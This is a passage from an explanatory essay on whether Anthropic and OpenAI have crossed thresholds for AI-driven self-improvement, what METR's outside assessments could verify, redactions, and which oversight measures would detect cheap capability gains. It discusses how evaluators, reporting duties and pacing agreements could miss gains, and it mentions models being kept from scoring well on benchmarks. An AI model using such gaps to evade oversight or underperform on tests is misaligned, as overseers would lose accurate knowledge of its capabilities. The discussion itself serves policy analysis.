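Whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff already had some help from AI. If that help raised the earlier rate by 10%, recent progress would be about 2.1 times the unassisted rate.

Like dprkay, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks part of the recent rise was a one-off jump with Mythos. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this reading leaves an acceleration of only about 1.4, or 1.5 with the same 10% correction. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact.

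After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic now seems to agree. In its latest filing for its stock market listing, Rodriguez reports, the company said it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself mean that current models are dangerous. METR judged that the July models might already have crossed it, but still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

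Anthropic planned to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and to monitor everything in its own AI development, by the time it crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company says in the filing only that it is evaluating the implications. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy provides for a risk report every three to six months and lets senior executives, the board and an outside trust block large capability advances.

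On 5 November, according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on how the company measures up to its policy. He said it would also describe new safety and security measures.

OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, not how fast research goes. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reached High for AI self-improvement if the help it gave, compared with 2024, was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Reaching High required stronger security. The next level, "Critical", covered fully automated AI research, including a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

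According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. In one test, each model had to speed up the training of a small language model. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that Astra cut training time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%. The test used short experiments, so the savings might not carry over to a large model.

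The two companies' thresholds measure different things. A model could help every researcher as much as a good assistant would without doubling the company's progress, because experiments might still take just as long. Governments therefore can't use these thresholds to tell which company has automated more of its research.

### What can outside assessors verify?

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an assessor's findings depend on access. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess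 whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers could check whether the report's argument made sense but had little independent means of checking the facts behind it.

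For the November assessment, METR could also examine internal data and interview staff. It concluded that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration overall, which nobody could have established from that report alone. thezvi reports that Anthropic still withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR also depended on the company's own records, so it could have missed errors or deliberate omissions in them.

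Some of the indicators that METR saw would be especially useful for detecting gains that need little extra compute. The most direct is algorithmic efficiency, which can rise even if a company never runs a larger training job. Scores for unreleased models show whether such gains, together, make models more capable, and spending on agents shows how heavily a company relies on agents.

Other indicators are better at showing when something changed than how much it changed. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working on their own for longer. The increase is larger than the gain in productivity, but its timing suggests when research speed may have changed.

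METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed periodically assessing each company as a whole instead of assessing models one by one. This approach suits gains from recombining methods, because one improved method may help every model a company is developing. The assessments would draw on real-world impacts, tests of the most capable models, extrapolation and information METR requests from the companies.

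### The argument over redactions

McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions to METR's roughly 100-page report make the work harder to check. His reasons for them include commercial sensitivity and a worry about helping rivals, and he says Anthropic is still weighing the decision.

METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Outsiders can't compare the hidden evidence with other sources or draw their own conclusions from it. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information, but it had to describe some redactions vaguely to avoid revealing that information.

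Anthropic's argument is strongest for details of its methods, since a good combination is much easier to copy than to find. It is weaker for overall rates of progress, because a rival that learns that a company's training methods became three times as efficient still doesn't know how the company did it. A separate figure for each stage of training might suggest to rivals where to look, but it would also help outsiders judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

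Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it had reasons to appear fast-moving to investors and to avoid alarming regulators. There is no evidence that this affected the redactions, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing what Anthropic removed.

Public data allow a partial check. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli used them to test METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. However, public data can't show how much AI contributed, and they lack scores for models that only Anthropic can use.

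Another option is to share the evidence without publishing it. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A second group of assessors could study the same material and reach its own estimate before reading METR's. If the two estimates agreed, the public would have more reason to trust the result, and rivals would learn little. Either approach would give more people access to sensitive information, which would increase the risk of a leak. Congress would also need staff who could interpret the evidence.

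### Would new rules detect a cheap gain?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. He also proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Other possible measures are legal duties to report important developments and agreed limits on the pace of progress.

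Suppose a company greatly improves an internal model by combining known methods, without a large new training run. Whether an oversight measure would detect this depends on how the measure is designed.

| Measure | A version that would miss the gain | A version that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They see only models that are close to release | They see internal scores and efficiency data all year |
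| Reporting duty | It applies when a training run exceeds a certain size | It applies when any model exceeds a certain capability |
| Agreed pacing | Companies limit the size of training runs | Companies limit the yearly rise in capability |

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of noticing a gain early, because they can ask about a surprising result while the work is under way. They also don't have to rely on one fixed indicator. But they would need enough staff to follow many projects, and a company could limit what they see or end a voluntary arrangement. They might also become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day.

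A reporting duty could cover companies that refuse to admit evaluators, but it works only if the company notices the development. Anthropic's August report disclosed that one of its safety classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An honest company could similarly fail to report that a new tool had made an old model much more capable. Regular tests would make this less likely.

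Companies that agree to pace their progress need a measure they all accept. If the agreement limited how much a capability index could rise each year, a company would have a reason to choose benchmarks that showed little progress or to stop its models from scoring well. Models could also improve quickly at research without raising the index much, as Model 2 seems to have done.

A limit on compute could slow this kind of progress even if it didn't help anyone detect it, but it would have to cover experiments as well as final training runs. In Weitzman's model, once testing is the bottleneck, halving the research budget halves the number of discoveries. Agents could make up some of the loss by choosing better experiments. But a company would still have to test its ideas, and governments can find large data centres more easily than a change to a training script.

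### The case against slowing down

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

One argument against agreeing to a slowdown is that companies outside the agreement would catch up. Recombination makes this a particular problem because a developer can test many small improvements without building anything outsiders would notice. A company that kept its promise might then lose its lead to one that didn't, without reducing overall risk much.

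Slowing down would also delay benefits, including for safety. The automated safety researchers that Chen and colleagues tested used the same general abilities as agents that do capability research, so some safety work would take longer if companies stopped improving those abilities. Companies could avoid some of this delay by letting safety teams use the best existing models during a slowdown, although the teams would still have to wait for better ones.

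The pace might also slow without any agreement. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. However, METR did not find any significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, which is a reason not to count on this slowdown.

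A pause could also be followed by a burst of progress. Suppose people keep publishing research that opens up 20 useful new combinations a year, but AI companies stop looking for them for two years. When work resumes, 40 combinations are waiting. If agents can find 100 a year, they will clear the backlog in about six months, even as new combinations arrive. The pause would still have delayed those discoveries, but governments and safety researchers would then have to deal with them over a much shorter period.
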